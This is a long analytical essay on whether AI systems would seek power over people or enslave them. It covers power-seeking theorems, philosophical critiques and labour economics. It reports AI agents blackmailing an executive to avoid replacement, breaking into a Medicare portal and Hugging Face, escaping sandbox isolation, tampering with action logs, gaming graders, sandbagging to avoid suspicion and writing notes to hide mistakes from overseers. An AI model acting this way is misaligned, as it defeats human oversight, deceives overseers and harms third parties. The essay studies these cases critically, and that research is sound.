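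They then prove a general version. Suppose that the options open to an agent after one action include a copy of all its options after another action. For any assignment of rewards that favours the smaller set, we can swap the rewards of the matching states and get an assignment that favours the larger set. So the smaller set can never win the count. (The theorem has some further conditions, mainly to stop the agent from reaching either set by another route.)

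This general form guarantees only that the larger set does at least as well as the smaller. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a stronger guarantee. In a small example environment, avoiding shutdown is best for at least three-quarters of the reshufflings of any reward function. The paper suggests that in Pac-Man, where a living player can reach thousands of different outcomes, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

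To connect options with power, Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average, over possible reward functions, of how well the agent could do from there. In symbols,

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the formula subtracts because the agent can no longer affect it. E is the average over reward functions. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent values later rewards, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn evenly from between 0 and 1, being shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state from which the agent can move at once to either of two resting places, and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the better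 of two draws. With three resting places, the power is 3/4.

This result answers the charge that only people who see machines as human could expect them to seek power. But it has serious limits, several of which Turner and colleagues point out. It concerns perfectly optimal agents in finite worlds, and no real system is perfectly optimal. It also counts every reshuffling equally, although designers try to choose good rewards and some reshufflings are much likelier than others. And "power" here means having options, which an agent can keep by going right at the fork without taking anything from anyone. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, but they also write that they do not yet formally understand "if, when, or why" power-seeking agents disempower anyone else.

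### What the philosophers dispute

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis on its own terms. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices we should expect her to make. In a single decision between two options, her desires are equally likely to favour either one, whatever the options are. Sia might prefer to repurpose humanity's atoms, or she might prefer to keep calculating digits of pi.

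When there are more options, or several decisions in a row, Gallow does find three biases. Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, keep her present desires, or give her more choices later. The third bias is close to what Turner and colleagues proved. But it is not a bias towards staying alive, as Gallow shows with a game of Russian roulette. Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or pull the trigger and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Since pulling the trigger can lead to more choices, a Sia with random desires will probably pull it.

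It is also unclear whether these biases would make Sia more likely to harm people. A world without humans might offer her fewer choices, because other agents tend to force decisions on us. Gallow writes that even if Sia is more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, she may not be at all likely to do either. Similarly, someone picking a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

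Gallow thinks that keeping one's desires is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. This matters because a machine that wants to keep its goals may not let people shut it down to change them. Even this item is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that a rational agent need not preserve its goals.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026), the most recent extended critique, separates three easily confused claims: that power would help most agents achieve their goals, that most agents are therefore likely to pursue power, and that they would pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third claim supports the fear of a takeover, and the usual arguments mainly support the first. Thorstad, also a philosopher, notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could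 get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

He objects to the theorem itself by replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Either people can make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland, which is hard to believe, or a sensible agent would treat all those states as roughly one. In the second case, we can't conclude much from the model showing shutdown as only one state.

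Dreamland seriously weakens the counting argument because it shows that the result depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world. It weakens Bostrom's informal argument less. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi has reason to avoid both shutdown and Dreamland, since it can't calculate pi in either. That reason follows from the machine's goal and doesn't depend on counting states.

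The main disagreement is over what a machine would want. Thorstad argues that a machine that has learned from good if imperfect training is unlikely to end up with values drastically at odds with ours. He compares this to his own case, where it is not just luck that he values helping an old lady across the street and abhors robbing her, rather than the reverse. He grants that training can go wrong. One simple agent, rewarded for seeing as few dry tomatoes as possible, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. But he finds no example that comes close to the failure a takeover would require, and he thinks language models understand moral instructions far better than such agents did. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons.

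The refusal is weak evidence, since a model's answer to a hypothetical question may be a poor guide to what it does as an agent. In the bank example, Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has other values that restrain him. People hope to give machines such values, but it is unclear whether they can do so reliably. Still, Thorstad is right to place the burden of proof on those who predict that machines will seize power. The step from "power is useful" to "machines will seize it" requires a claim about how training shapes what machines care about, and neither the theorem nor Bostrom's thesis contains one.

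Whether a machine has reason to seek power also depends on how strong it is. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that instrumental convergence contains "at least an element of truth" but may not help much with prediction, because without knowing an agent's goals we often can't tell which of its options gives it more power. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. This seems plausible, because a weak agent that tries to seize power risks failure and punishment, while a very strong one risks little. Gallow objects that a drawback is just something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says that seizing power has few drawbacks for a superintelligence is already guessing at its desires. That is true of drawbacks such as effort or guilt, but the risk of failure threatens almost any goal, and it shrinks as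 the agent gets stronger.

### Where the two sides stand in 2026

LeCun has not changed his mind. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. He expects them to work like a staff of research assistants, some better at research than the scientists they serve, and says that "we will still be their boss" because people use these tools to help themselves. This is a fair description of what people want from AI, but it does not explain why an assistant better than its boss at everything would keep taking orders. An explanation would again have to be about what the assistant wants.

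Russell was still using the gorilla problem in December 2025, in The Diary Of CEO's interview *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI* (2025). Bove (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race* that by February 2026 he was accusing technology executives of playing Russian roulette with humanity. He was warning of extinction. Thorstad, too, argues about whether machines would disempower humanity, without discussing human farms.

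### Rule over people, or removal of obstacles?

If instrumental convergence holds in the strong form that Thorstad doubts, a powerful machine would have two reasons to take an interest in people. They could interfere with it by switching it off or building a rival, and they occupy land and use energy that it could use for something else. Bostrom adds that human bodies are a physical resource.

None of this gives the machine a reason to rule people. Once they can no longer interfere, it gains nothing more by giving them orders. It could reach that point by killing them, but also by disarming them, moving out of their reach, or becoming so useful that nobody dares to turn it off. If it wants their land, it can take it. Ruling people would take continuing effort and resources, since someone has to watch them and keep them fed. So the argument gives a machine much more reason to remove obstacles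 than to rule.

The argument for rule needs a further assumption about the machine's goals or situation. The machine might care about people a little. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that states seek power without obliterating all their competitors, partly because they may give at least some weight to the welfare of foreigners. A machine with a similarly modest concern for people might spare their lives but still prevent them from switching it off. Or its goal might require living people, as in "With Folded Hands", where the robots have orders to keep everyone safe and therefore can't leave anyone alone. A machine might also need people to run its power stations until it could replace them. Warwick's human farms require a stronger assumption than any of these, that people would be worth keeping permanently for their labour.

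A machine could subjugate people without giving them orders. Gorillas are in people's power even though people seldom tell them what to do. If a machine took away people's means of stopping it and then ignored them, they would be in much the same position. They might live undisturbed for a long time, but only until the machine had a use for the place where they lived.

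## Do today's AI systems try to gain control over people?

AI agents have blackmailed people in simulations and broken into real computers, but there is little sign so far that any of them sought power over people for its own sake. Usually the agent was trying to finish a task. Some agents were also trying to get a high score from a grader, the automated scorer that developers use in reinforcement learning. This training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, including any cheating the grader failed to detect.

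These motives are hard to tell apart by observing behaviour alone. An agent that threatens its supervisor might want control over the supervisor, or it might threaten anyone who blocked its work. The most useful experiments therefore change one part of the situation and check whether the behaviour changes.

### Blackmail in a fictional company

The best-known experiment of this kind is Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, from 2025. The researchers gave a model the role of Alex, an agent that could read all of a fictional company's emails and send its own, and instructed it to serve American interests. The emails showed that the company was adopting a more global outlook, and that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex that day with a model that shared this outlook. They also showed that Kyle was having an affair, but nobody told Alex to use this to blackmail him.

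The researchers ran this scenario 100 times with each of 16 models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed Kyle in 96% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80% and its GPT-4o in 15%, while Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did so only after the researchers added to the prompt. They also tested versions that removed the conflict over goals, the threat of replacement, or both.

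| What the model faced | Harmful act available | How often models did it |
|---|---|---|
| A conflict over goals and a threat of replacement | Blackmail | 0% to 96% of runs, depending on the model |
| A threat of replacement only | Blackmail | 0% to 86% |
| A conflict over goals only | Leaking secrets to a rival firm | 4% to 100% |
| Neither | Blackmail or leaking | Never, apart from one leak |

The leaks look like attempts to finish a task. In that version, the emails guaranteed that nobody would shut the model down, and leaking would not have given it more influence in the company, so neither survival nor power easily explains why it leaked.

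The version with only a threat of replacement is harder to interpret, because the models reacted so differently. GPT-4.1 almost entirely stopped blackmailing once it had no goal to defend, which suggests that the goal had driven the blackmail. Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs. Instrumental convergence doesn't explain this very well, because the emails said the replacement had exactly the same priorities, so it would have pursued any goal the model had. Some models wrote that they could not verify this, and others declared that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic could not tell how much of the behaviour came from a desire to survive, from bad reasoning or from suspicion of the set-up.

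Some models may have wanted to survive, but Alex demanded only that Kyle cancel the replacement. It did not try to run the company or keep control over Kyle. In the version with neither a threat nor a conflict, the models still had the compromising emails but did not use them. This is some evidence against a general desire for power over people, since an agent with that desire would have had a use for the emails in any version.

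The setting was very artificial. The researchers had revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more often. They had also closed off the honest alternatives, with emails implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that his superiors could not be reached. The emails mentioned the affair and the shutdown close together, which may have suggested that the models were supposed to use the affair to prevent the shutdown. In a still more contrived version, Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen, and nine of the ten models cancelled the emergency alert in at least some runs. Anthropic wrote at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

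Later Claude models do much better. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a blackmail rate near zero, but Anthropic had trained that model on scenarios much like the test. In situations unlike its training, it still misbehaves far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models, which were not trained on such scenarios.

Kutasov and colleagues also tested what kind of training reduces misbehaviour. Training on about 10,000 examples in which an AI turned down similar temptations only lowered the average rate of misbehaviour on three tests from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, worked about as well as the best of the larger sets.

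They conclude that the blackmail mostly came from a gap in training. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 had consisted largely of ordinary chat, so the model had learned little about how to behave as an agent and fell back on what it had absorbed in pretraining, probably including fiction about AI. If this is right, the models had no settled ambition that training had to overcome, but a model could still behave badly in any situation its developers failed to anticipate.

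### Break-ins on the job

By October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, mostly from May and June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one case, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first refused its request. In another, a model that needed to make a payment during a test used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. It had asked itself whether it had permission and decided that the money was "effectively abandoned".

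Another agent broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency, then took public and non-public files from Medicare's portal. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records. The company did not email the Australian agency responsible for the portal until 10 September, and the agency's staff didn't see the email until the next day. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's response.

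In each of these cases, the agent sought data or a means of payment that its task called for. People were involved mainly as the owners of what the agent took. Some agents wrote that they might be doing wrong and carried on anyway. This fits Russell's reply to Rodney Brooks that a machine can understand the trouble it causes without caring about it.

One case does sound like a bid for independence. Forlini reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) that an unreleased OpenAI model left notes for its future self 27 times during training. In one, the model wrote that its future self did not answer to corporations or governments and should "feel no obligation to be subservient". It wrote about refusing orders, not giving them, and described its relationship with the user as "one of equals". The note also resembles the prompts that people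 write to make chatbots drop their rules, so the model may have been reproducing a familiar kind of text. An OpenAI researcher called the notes relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern. They would be much stronger evidence if the model had acted on them, but Forlini does not report that it did.

### The Hugging Face attack

The most serious incident took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they set up a shared message board, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. The AI evaluation organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, estimates that about 1,200 agents used the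 board and about 700 joined the attack.

They did this for a test score. Many of the test's tasks were impossible, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already found the expected answer by cheating, but they believed the grader would also check how they got it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to learn more about the grader. The grader did not check how they got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

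METR found that at least a fifth of the agents showed interest in tampering with the records of their actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people. In at least one other case, agents did set out to deceive people. According to Forlini, a model in training left itself notes to hide mistakes from its human overseer and to be "transparent only if asked".

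Even so, trying to please the grader doesn't explain everything that happened on the board. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting passwords, access and information that might be useful to the "collective". This is close to what instrumental convergence predicts. But other agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. An agent that cared only about its own score or survival would not have volunteered.

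The collective was not much like the Borg. Agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause, and some refused to take part. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." But refusal was rare once the attack was under way. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours beforehand joined in.

These findings call for caution for two reasons. First, the agents ran without many of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. In a later test, the company found that its usual ChatGPT set-up could cut the rate of such break-ins more than a hundredfold. Second, METR's investigators had far too much material to read in six days, so they left most of it to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part in the attack. The investigators write that they can't rule out being misled by these agents.

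### Models that work for the grader

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that earlier training had probably taught OpenAI's agents to cheat. Forlini quotes his explanation that when the scoring program misses the cheating, "it pays out anyway", and the model becomes more likely to cheat the next time. A model might learn particular tricks this way, or it might learn more generally to work out what the grader rewards and do that.

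In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a test of whether a model follows its grader or its developers' intentions. The two are normally hard to distinguish because the grader rewards what the developers intend. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy then favors finishing the task over honesty more than the second does, the model is following the grader.

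In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then finds that it needs the tool to finish its work. The test used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Reading that the grader rewards finishing rather than honesty thus multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about two in the early version and by almost 70 in the late one.

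They found a similar trend with choices that have no moral weight, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in a program. Across 14 coding tests, the late version followed the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and even (fictional) European law more than the early version did. The results changed comparatively little over training when the documents described a conflict between two of the other authorities, which makes it less likely that the later model was simply better at absorbing documents. However, the trend was weak or uncertain on some of the tests, and a finished product with safety training might not behave the same way.

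A model like the late version of o3 has no evident interest in ruling anyone. It keeps or breaks its promises depending on what it expects to be scored on. But Højmark and colleagues note that their test cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to avoid being changed or to gain influence later. They add that a reward-seeking model might, in the extreme case, try to seize control of the scoring itself, which would put it in conflict with the people who run it.

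### Models that suspect a test

A good score on any of these tests means less if the model can tell it is being tested. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models that recognized a test of whether they would side with the grader or with users. One model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also treated the set-up as a test and wrote its code the way users were supposed to like it. These examples show that a model can pass such a test by doing what it thinks the grader wants, though they are hand-picked and so don't show how common this reasoning is.

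They also cite a case from Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos model. A model obtained a task's correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that suspects it is being tested could still behave well for good reasons, but its suspicion makes it hard to know how it would act if it suspected nothing.

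Anthropic's blackmail experiment suggests that a model's behaviour could depend heavily on whether it thinks it is being tested. In one version, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether its situation was real. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. A model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour, so this doesn't prove that the model behaves well only when it thinks someone is watching. But the model blackmailed less when it said it was in a test, which is evidence against the idea that the blackmail was play-acting for the researchers.

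Counting only the suspicions that models write down may also understate the problem. Højmark and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of Claude Opus 4.8 that found internal signs that the model was taking a grader into account in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned a grader.

### Early power-seeking, or stubborn tools?

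Some commentators think the predicted search for power has already begun. In *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, the blogger thezvi describes OpenAI's models as using "early forms of instrumental convergence" to complete tasks against their instructions, and calls this the most classic failure. The LessWrong critique *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* argues that OpenAI is wrong to see the Hugging Face attack as a "mostly prosaic" problem.

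OpenAI attributes the attack to fairly ordinary causes: training that rewarded cheating, agents that would not give up on impossible tasks, and agents that trusted one another too readily. It still calls the incident a warning shot. Its remedies include graders that reward an agent for recognising a broken task and stopping. On this view, the agents are over-persistent tools, and better training and tighter security should help.

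The two readings are closer than they sound, because instrumental convergence doesn't require an interest in people. A tool that gathers passwords because they are useful is a small example of what Bostrom described. The readings differ mainly on what happens as agents get stronger. If the behaviour comes from particular flaws in training, developers can probably reduce it, and the falling rates for newer Claude models are encouraging. If it comes from pursuing difficult goals in general, fixing one form may leave the others in place, and stronger agents will have more powerful means available.

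The 2026 incidents weaken Thorstad's argument that no known example of bad training comes close to what a takeover would require. Hundreds of agents breaking into another company's systems is much more serious than a watering robot with a bucket on its head. It still falls far short of an attempt to disempower humanity, and nothing in the agents' published reasoning suggests they planned one. METR did not investigate whether they would have done worse things in other circumstances.

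### What a wish to dominate would look like

To show that an agent wants to dominate people, researchers would have to find it seeking control that its task doesn't need. Suppose an agent could do a job equally well, and earn the same score, by asking people for help or by threatening them. If it regularly chose threats across unrelated jobs, that would be hard to explain as persistence. The evidence would be even stronger if the agent kept control over people after finishing the job, or spent effort controlling people who could not interfere with it.

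Such an experiment could fail if the model suspected it was being tested, but the method of Højmark and colleagues might help because it changes what a model believes through training rather than through the prompt. They suggest that researchers could use it to study other dispositions. For example, researchers could train one copy of a model to believe that the people around it can shut it down, and another to believe that they can't. If only the first copy tried to control those people, it would probably be trying to remove an obstacle. If both did, and neither had anything else to gain by it, a wish to dominate would become a serious explanation.

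## Would machines have any use for enslaved humans?

A machine with no wish to dominate anyone might still enslave people if their labour was worth more than it cost to keep them. Human slaveholders were mostly motivated by profit too, and economists have worked out when forced labour is profitable. Their analysis applies fairly easily to machines because it depends on costs and output rather than on what kind of being the owner is.

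### When forced labour pays

Russian peasants were free before 1550 and were serfs a hundred years later. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, traces the change to a shortage of labour. The Muscovite state needed a large army and gave its servicemen land to live on. But land was plentiful and peasants were few, so landowners had to outbid one another for workers, which left them little for themselves. The state gradually took away the peasants' right to move, and landowners could then keep most of what their peasants produced beyond subsistence.

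Domar expected owning people to become pointless once labour was plentiful. As the population grows and land runs short, wages fall towards subsistence. A free worker then costs hardly more than a slave and is probably more productive and less trouble. In Domar's calculation, an owner keeps a slave only if the slave's output, minus upkeep, is worth more than a free worker's output, minus wages.

Owners also have to stop their captives from leaving. *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) models an employer's profit as the value of the output minus pay and the cost of "guns". The term covers guards, confiscated identity papers, courts that favor the employer and anything else that makes it harder for a worker to refuse.

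Enslavement pays only if a captive produces more than it costs to feed and guard them, and only if nothing else does the job more cheaply. Suppose a captive produces 10 units of value a day and costs 6 to feed and 2 to guard. The owner gains 2. If a robot does the same work for 3, the owner gains 7. Although the captive is still profitable, the owner does better by spending the whole budget on robots, because 24 units a day will keep either three captives, who produce 30, or eight robots, which produce 80. Captives are worth keeping only if something other than money limits the supply of robots.

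The historical evidence for this kind of reasoning is decent but mixed. In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie analysed data from 1757 on 11,349 Bohemian serf villages and found that landlords used more coercion where labour was scarcer relative to land. But serfdom did not return to England after the Black Death made labour scarce, and Domar admits that his hypothesis does little to explain why. He thinks landowners also needed a government willing and able to enforce serfdom. After an AI takeover, the machines would presumably already have the power to enforce it themselves.

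In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, cheap robots would lower the value of what people make, which gives employers less reason to use force. But robots would also take the other jobs that workers might escape to, and employers in the model use more force on workers with worse alternatives. The net effect depends on whether the value of the work falls faster than the value of the alternatives. Once the work is worth less than the worker's food, however, no employer gains by forcing anyone to do it.

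### What comparative advantage guarantees

Some economists hope that superior machines would trade with people rather than enslave or kill them. They base this hope on comparative advantage, the ability to produce something while giving up less of other goods than a trading partner would. David Ricardo, a British economist of the early nineteenth century, used the idea to explain why a country gains from trade even with a neighbour that is worse at making everything.

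*Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a short online essay, gives an example with hamburgers and cat videos. A person uses 10,000 joules to make either one. A machine uses 5 joules to make a hamburger and 20 to make a video. The machine is far better at both, but it could make four hamburgers with the energy it uses for one video, whereas the person could make only one. So the person makes a video and swaps it for two of the machine's hamburgers. The person gets two hamburgers for 10,000 joules instead of 20,000, and the machine gets a video for 10 joules instead of 20.

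The trade benefits both sides, but it doesn't guarantee the person a living. The machine will never give more than four hamburgers for a video, because it could make its own for that. If the person can make only one video a day and needs five hamburgers to stay healthy, they will slowly starve despite the trade.

The person isn't safe from robbery either. The machine saves 10 joules by trading for a video, but if it seizes the 10,000 joules that the person would have used, it can make 500 videos. The essay concludes that the machine would attempt the robbery even with a one in fifty thousand chance of success. That seems to ignore the trade the machine would lose if it failed. If it would lose only that trade, the robbery would be worthwhile only with a better than one in a thousand chance of success, which still gives the person little protection.

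*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* explains that Ricardo's theory compares trading with being left alone, so it assumes that each side owns itself and can decline to trade. If England had conquered Portugal instead of buying its wine, the English ruler would still have wanted each country to make what it was relatively good at, but the ruler would have decided whether the Portuguese gained anything from this. Comparative advantage can therefore describe how a slaveholder assigns tasks just as well as it describes a free market.

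### Wages when machines can do every job

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* turns the worry about starvation into an economic forecast. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in all kinds of work, including physical work. The essay starts from a standard formula for an economy's output,

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c,

where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, W is land, and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the output that one more worker would add. If AI can do any job, each new AI worker adds to L. Machines can build more capital as well, but they can't build more land.

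Suppose the exponents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If labour and capital both double while land and technology stay the same, the wage falls by about 7%. If they both grow about a thousandfold, it halves. Better technology could more than make up for this and, according to the essay, may do so for many years. But technology can't improve forever, and land and energy would remain scarce. The essay puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100 years.

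In *We Won't be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) is less gloomy about wages. He calculates that a worker's pay would settle at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace them. Since computing power has other uses, that value never falls to zero, and average wages could be higher than before AGI. But workers' share of total income would shrink towards zero as computing power grew. The two forecasts differ largely because Restrepo assumes that computing power can grow without limit, while Epoch AI's essay focuses on the resources that can't.

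Restrepo also explains why comparative advantage would not reserve any essential kind of work for people. Suppose machines produced all the energy and people grew all the food. The energy supply would keep growing but the food supply would not, so food would limit the whole economy's growth until machines started farming too. People might still farm alongside them, or do work that the economy can grow without, such as arts and crafts.

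Low wages would hurt people who have to live on them, but they would also weaken the motive for slavery. If the most a person can earn is less than the cost of their food, an owner who has to feed them loses money. Epoch AI points out that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity, but these all depend on somebody continuing to respect human property or human needs, which a takeover would put in doubt.

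### The case that trade beats plunder

The economist Bob Murphy thinks it would be irrational for a superintelligence to destroy or enslave humanity. In *I Will Fear No Evil* (2015), he argues that slavery makes more sense than genocide, but that private property and self-ownership make more sense than slavery, which is so inefficient that it makes almost everybody poorer. He suggests that the best way to keep a powerful machine friendly is to make sure it has read the economist David Ricardo.

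This argument doesn't separate the owner's interests from everyone else's. Domar notes that abolishing slavery can be in the national interest but not in an individual owner's. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, coercion always lowers total welfare, but employers use it because they gain from it. A machine that enslaved people would be in the owner's position, and it would weigh the slaves' losses only if it cared about them.

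Robin Hanson, another economist, bases his argument on law rather than on the value of human work. In *Prefer Law to Values*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he compares people in an age of far more capable robots with retirees choosing a country to live in. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly want neighbours who respect property. Hanson argues that people should likewise mainly want robots that respect property, and that the robots' other values matter much less. In another post, *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he adds that everyone else could agree to kill or enslave today's retirees, but they don't.

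Hanson's argument is stronger than Murphy's because it works even if human labour is worthless. If machines used the same property law to keep the peace among themselves, they might hesitate to make an exception for humans, since any of them could be the next exception. But workers have a reason to protect retirees' property that machines would not have to protect ours, since most workers expect to retire and have retired parents, while no machine expects to become human. A legal order can also last a long time while excluding a large group, as it did in the American South, where slaveholders protected property among themselves while treating other people as property.

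Noah Smith, an economics blogger, makes the best-known recent case that people would keep well-paid jobs. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies* quotes his argument at length before criticising it. Smith expects something, perhaps the supply of chips, to limit the number of AI systems. All of them would then be busy with their most valuable work, leaving other jobs for people, even ones AI could do better.

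According to the critique, a machine may need less time to do a job than to explain it to a person. A person may also waste valuable materials, or do the job so badly that nobody wants the result. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* compares this to accepting a toddler's offer to cook dinner with $77 worth of ingredients. The toddler has a comparative advantage in something, but most parents would pay to keep the child out of the kitchen. These problems also apply to slavery, because someone has to instruct enslaved people and check their work.

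Smith accepts that AI could drive up the price of energy until people can't afford food. He expects governments to prevent this by taxing AI owners or limiting AI's energy use. That is plausible while people run the government, but it is no reassurance about what would happen after a takeover.

### Horses and cattle

Murphy asks whether anyone has ever wanted to wipe out horses to stop them from using up the Earth's resources. His readers replied that something similar had already happened. Marginal Revolution's *Does the theory of comparative advantage apply to horses?* (2012) recounts that tractors and engines reduced the need for draft horses, and that owners sold many of them for slaughter. Horses still had a comparative advantage in something, but their work no longer earned enough to cover the cost of their hay.

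The history of horses is a little more encouraging than the slogan about glue factories suggests. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* says, without giving a source, that the American horse population fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959 and has since recovered to around 6.65 million. People now keep horses mostly because they enjoy riding them. The fall of more than three-quarters happened without anyone hating horses, and a similar fall in the human population would be a catastrophe, though not extinction.

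*AGI will not make labor worthless* objects that people differ from horses because they can use new technology and own capital. A tractor makes a person more productive but does nothing for a horse. People who own shares in AI companies could also get richer as their labour lost value. This is a good reason not to compare human workers to horses in an ordinary economic transition, but it is weaker if a machine has already taken over, because people would own capital only as long as the machine let them.

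Cattle are a better precedent for enslavement than horses. People are much more powerful than cattle, but instead of getting rid of them, they breed them in enormous numbers because cattle turn grass, which people can't eat, into milk and meat. Breeders have also made cattle docile, which makes them easier to guard, and Warwick's gelded labourers are a human version of the same idea. So a stronger species can have a use for a weaker one.

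Most draft horses disappeared after engineers found a cheap substitute for their muscles. Cattle remain because no one has yet found an equally cheap substitute for everything a cow provides. If someone did, most cattle would probably disappear too. Anyone who expects machines to farm people therefore has to name a product of the human body that machines would want and couldn't make more cheaply themselves.

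### The Matrix power plant

In *The Matrix*, machines keep people in pods and use them as a source of energy. An adult who eats 2,400 kilocalories a day takes in about 10 million joules, which averages roughly 116 watts, about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb uses. The body can't give back more energy than this, because all its energy comes from food.

A human body used as a power source would return far less energy than it consumed as food. A resting body gives off nearly all of that energy as heat, and little useful power can be drawn from something only slightly warmer than its surroundings. Even a perfect engine running between a body at 37°C and a room at 20°C could turn only about 5% of the heat into electricity, or about 6 watts per person. Burning the same food in a power station with an efficiency of 40% would yield about 46 watts. Solar panels on the land where the crops grow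 would yield even more.

The film's machines feed the dead to the living, but this can't replace all the energy the living use, since a dead body contains only part of the energy that went into it. The machines are also said to have a form of fusion. If so, the fusion reactors produce the power and the people use up some of it.

The human brain is a more plausible resource for machines than body heat. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that all the world's computers together could perform about 10^21 as of 2023. By these figures, the computers matched only 1,000 to 100,000 brains, each of which runs on about 20 watts. But nobody can load a program into a brain. To use one, a machine would have to get the person to think about the problem, which is ordinary mental labour, and AI systems already do much of that faster than people.

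### While machines still need human hands

People are hardest to replace in physical work. Most humanoid robots are still in laboratories and showrooms, as Sellers reported, and they are a long way from running a power station or a chip factory without people. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity. If an AI took over in the next few years, it would need human workers for a time, and enslavement looks most plausible during that period.

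The machine would still have alternatives to slavery. If robots are clumsy and free workers are available, the earlier example changes as shown below. The figures are invented and show only how the choice depends on the costs.

| Source of labour | Daily output | Daily cost | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy robot | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Captive with human guards | 10 | 6 for food, 2 for guarding | 2 |
| Free worker | 12 | 9 in wages | 3 |
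| Captive under cheap automated surveillance | 10 | 6 for food, 0.5 for guarding | 3.5 |

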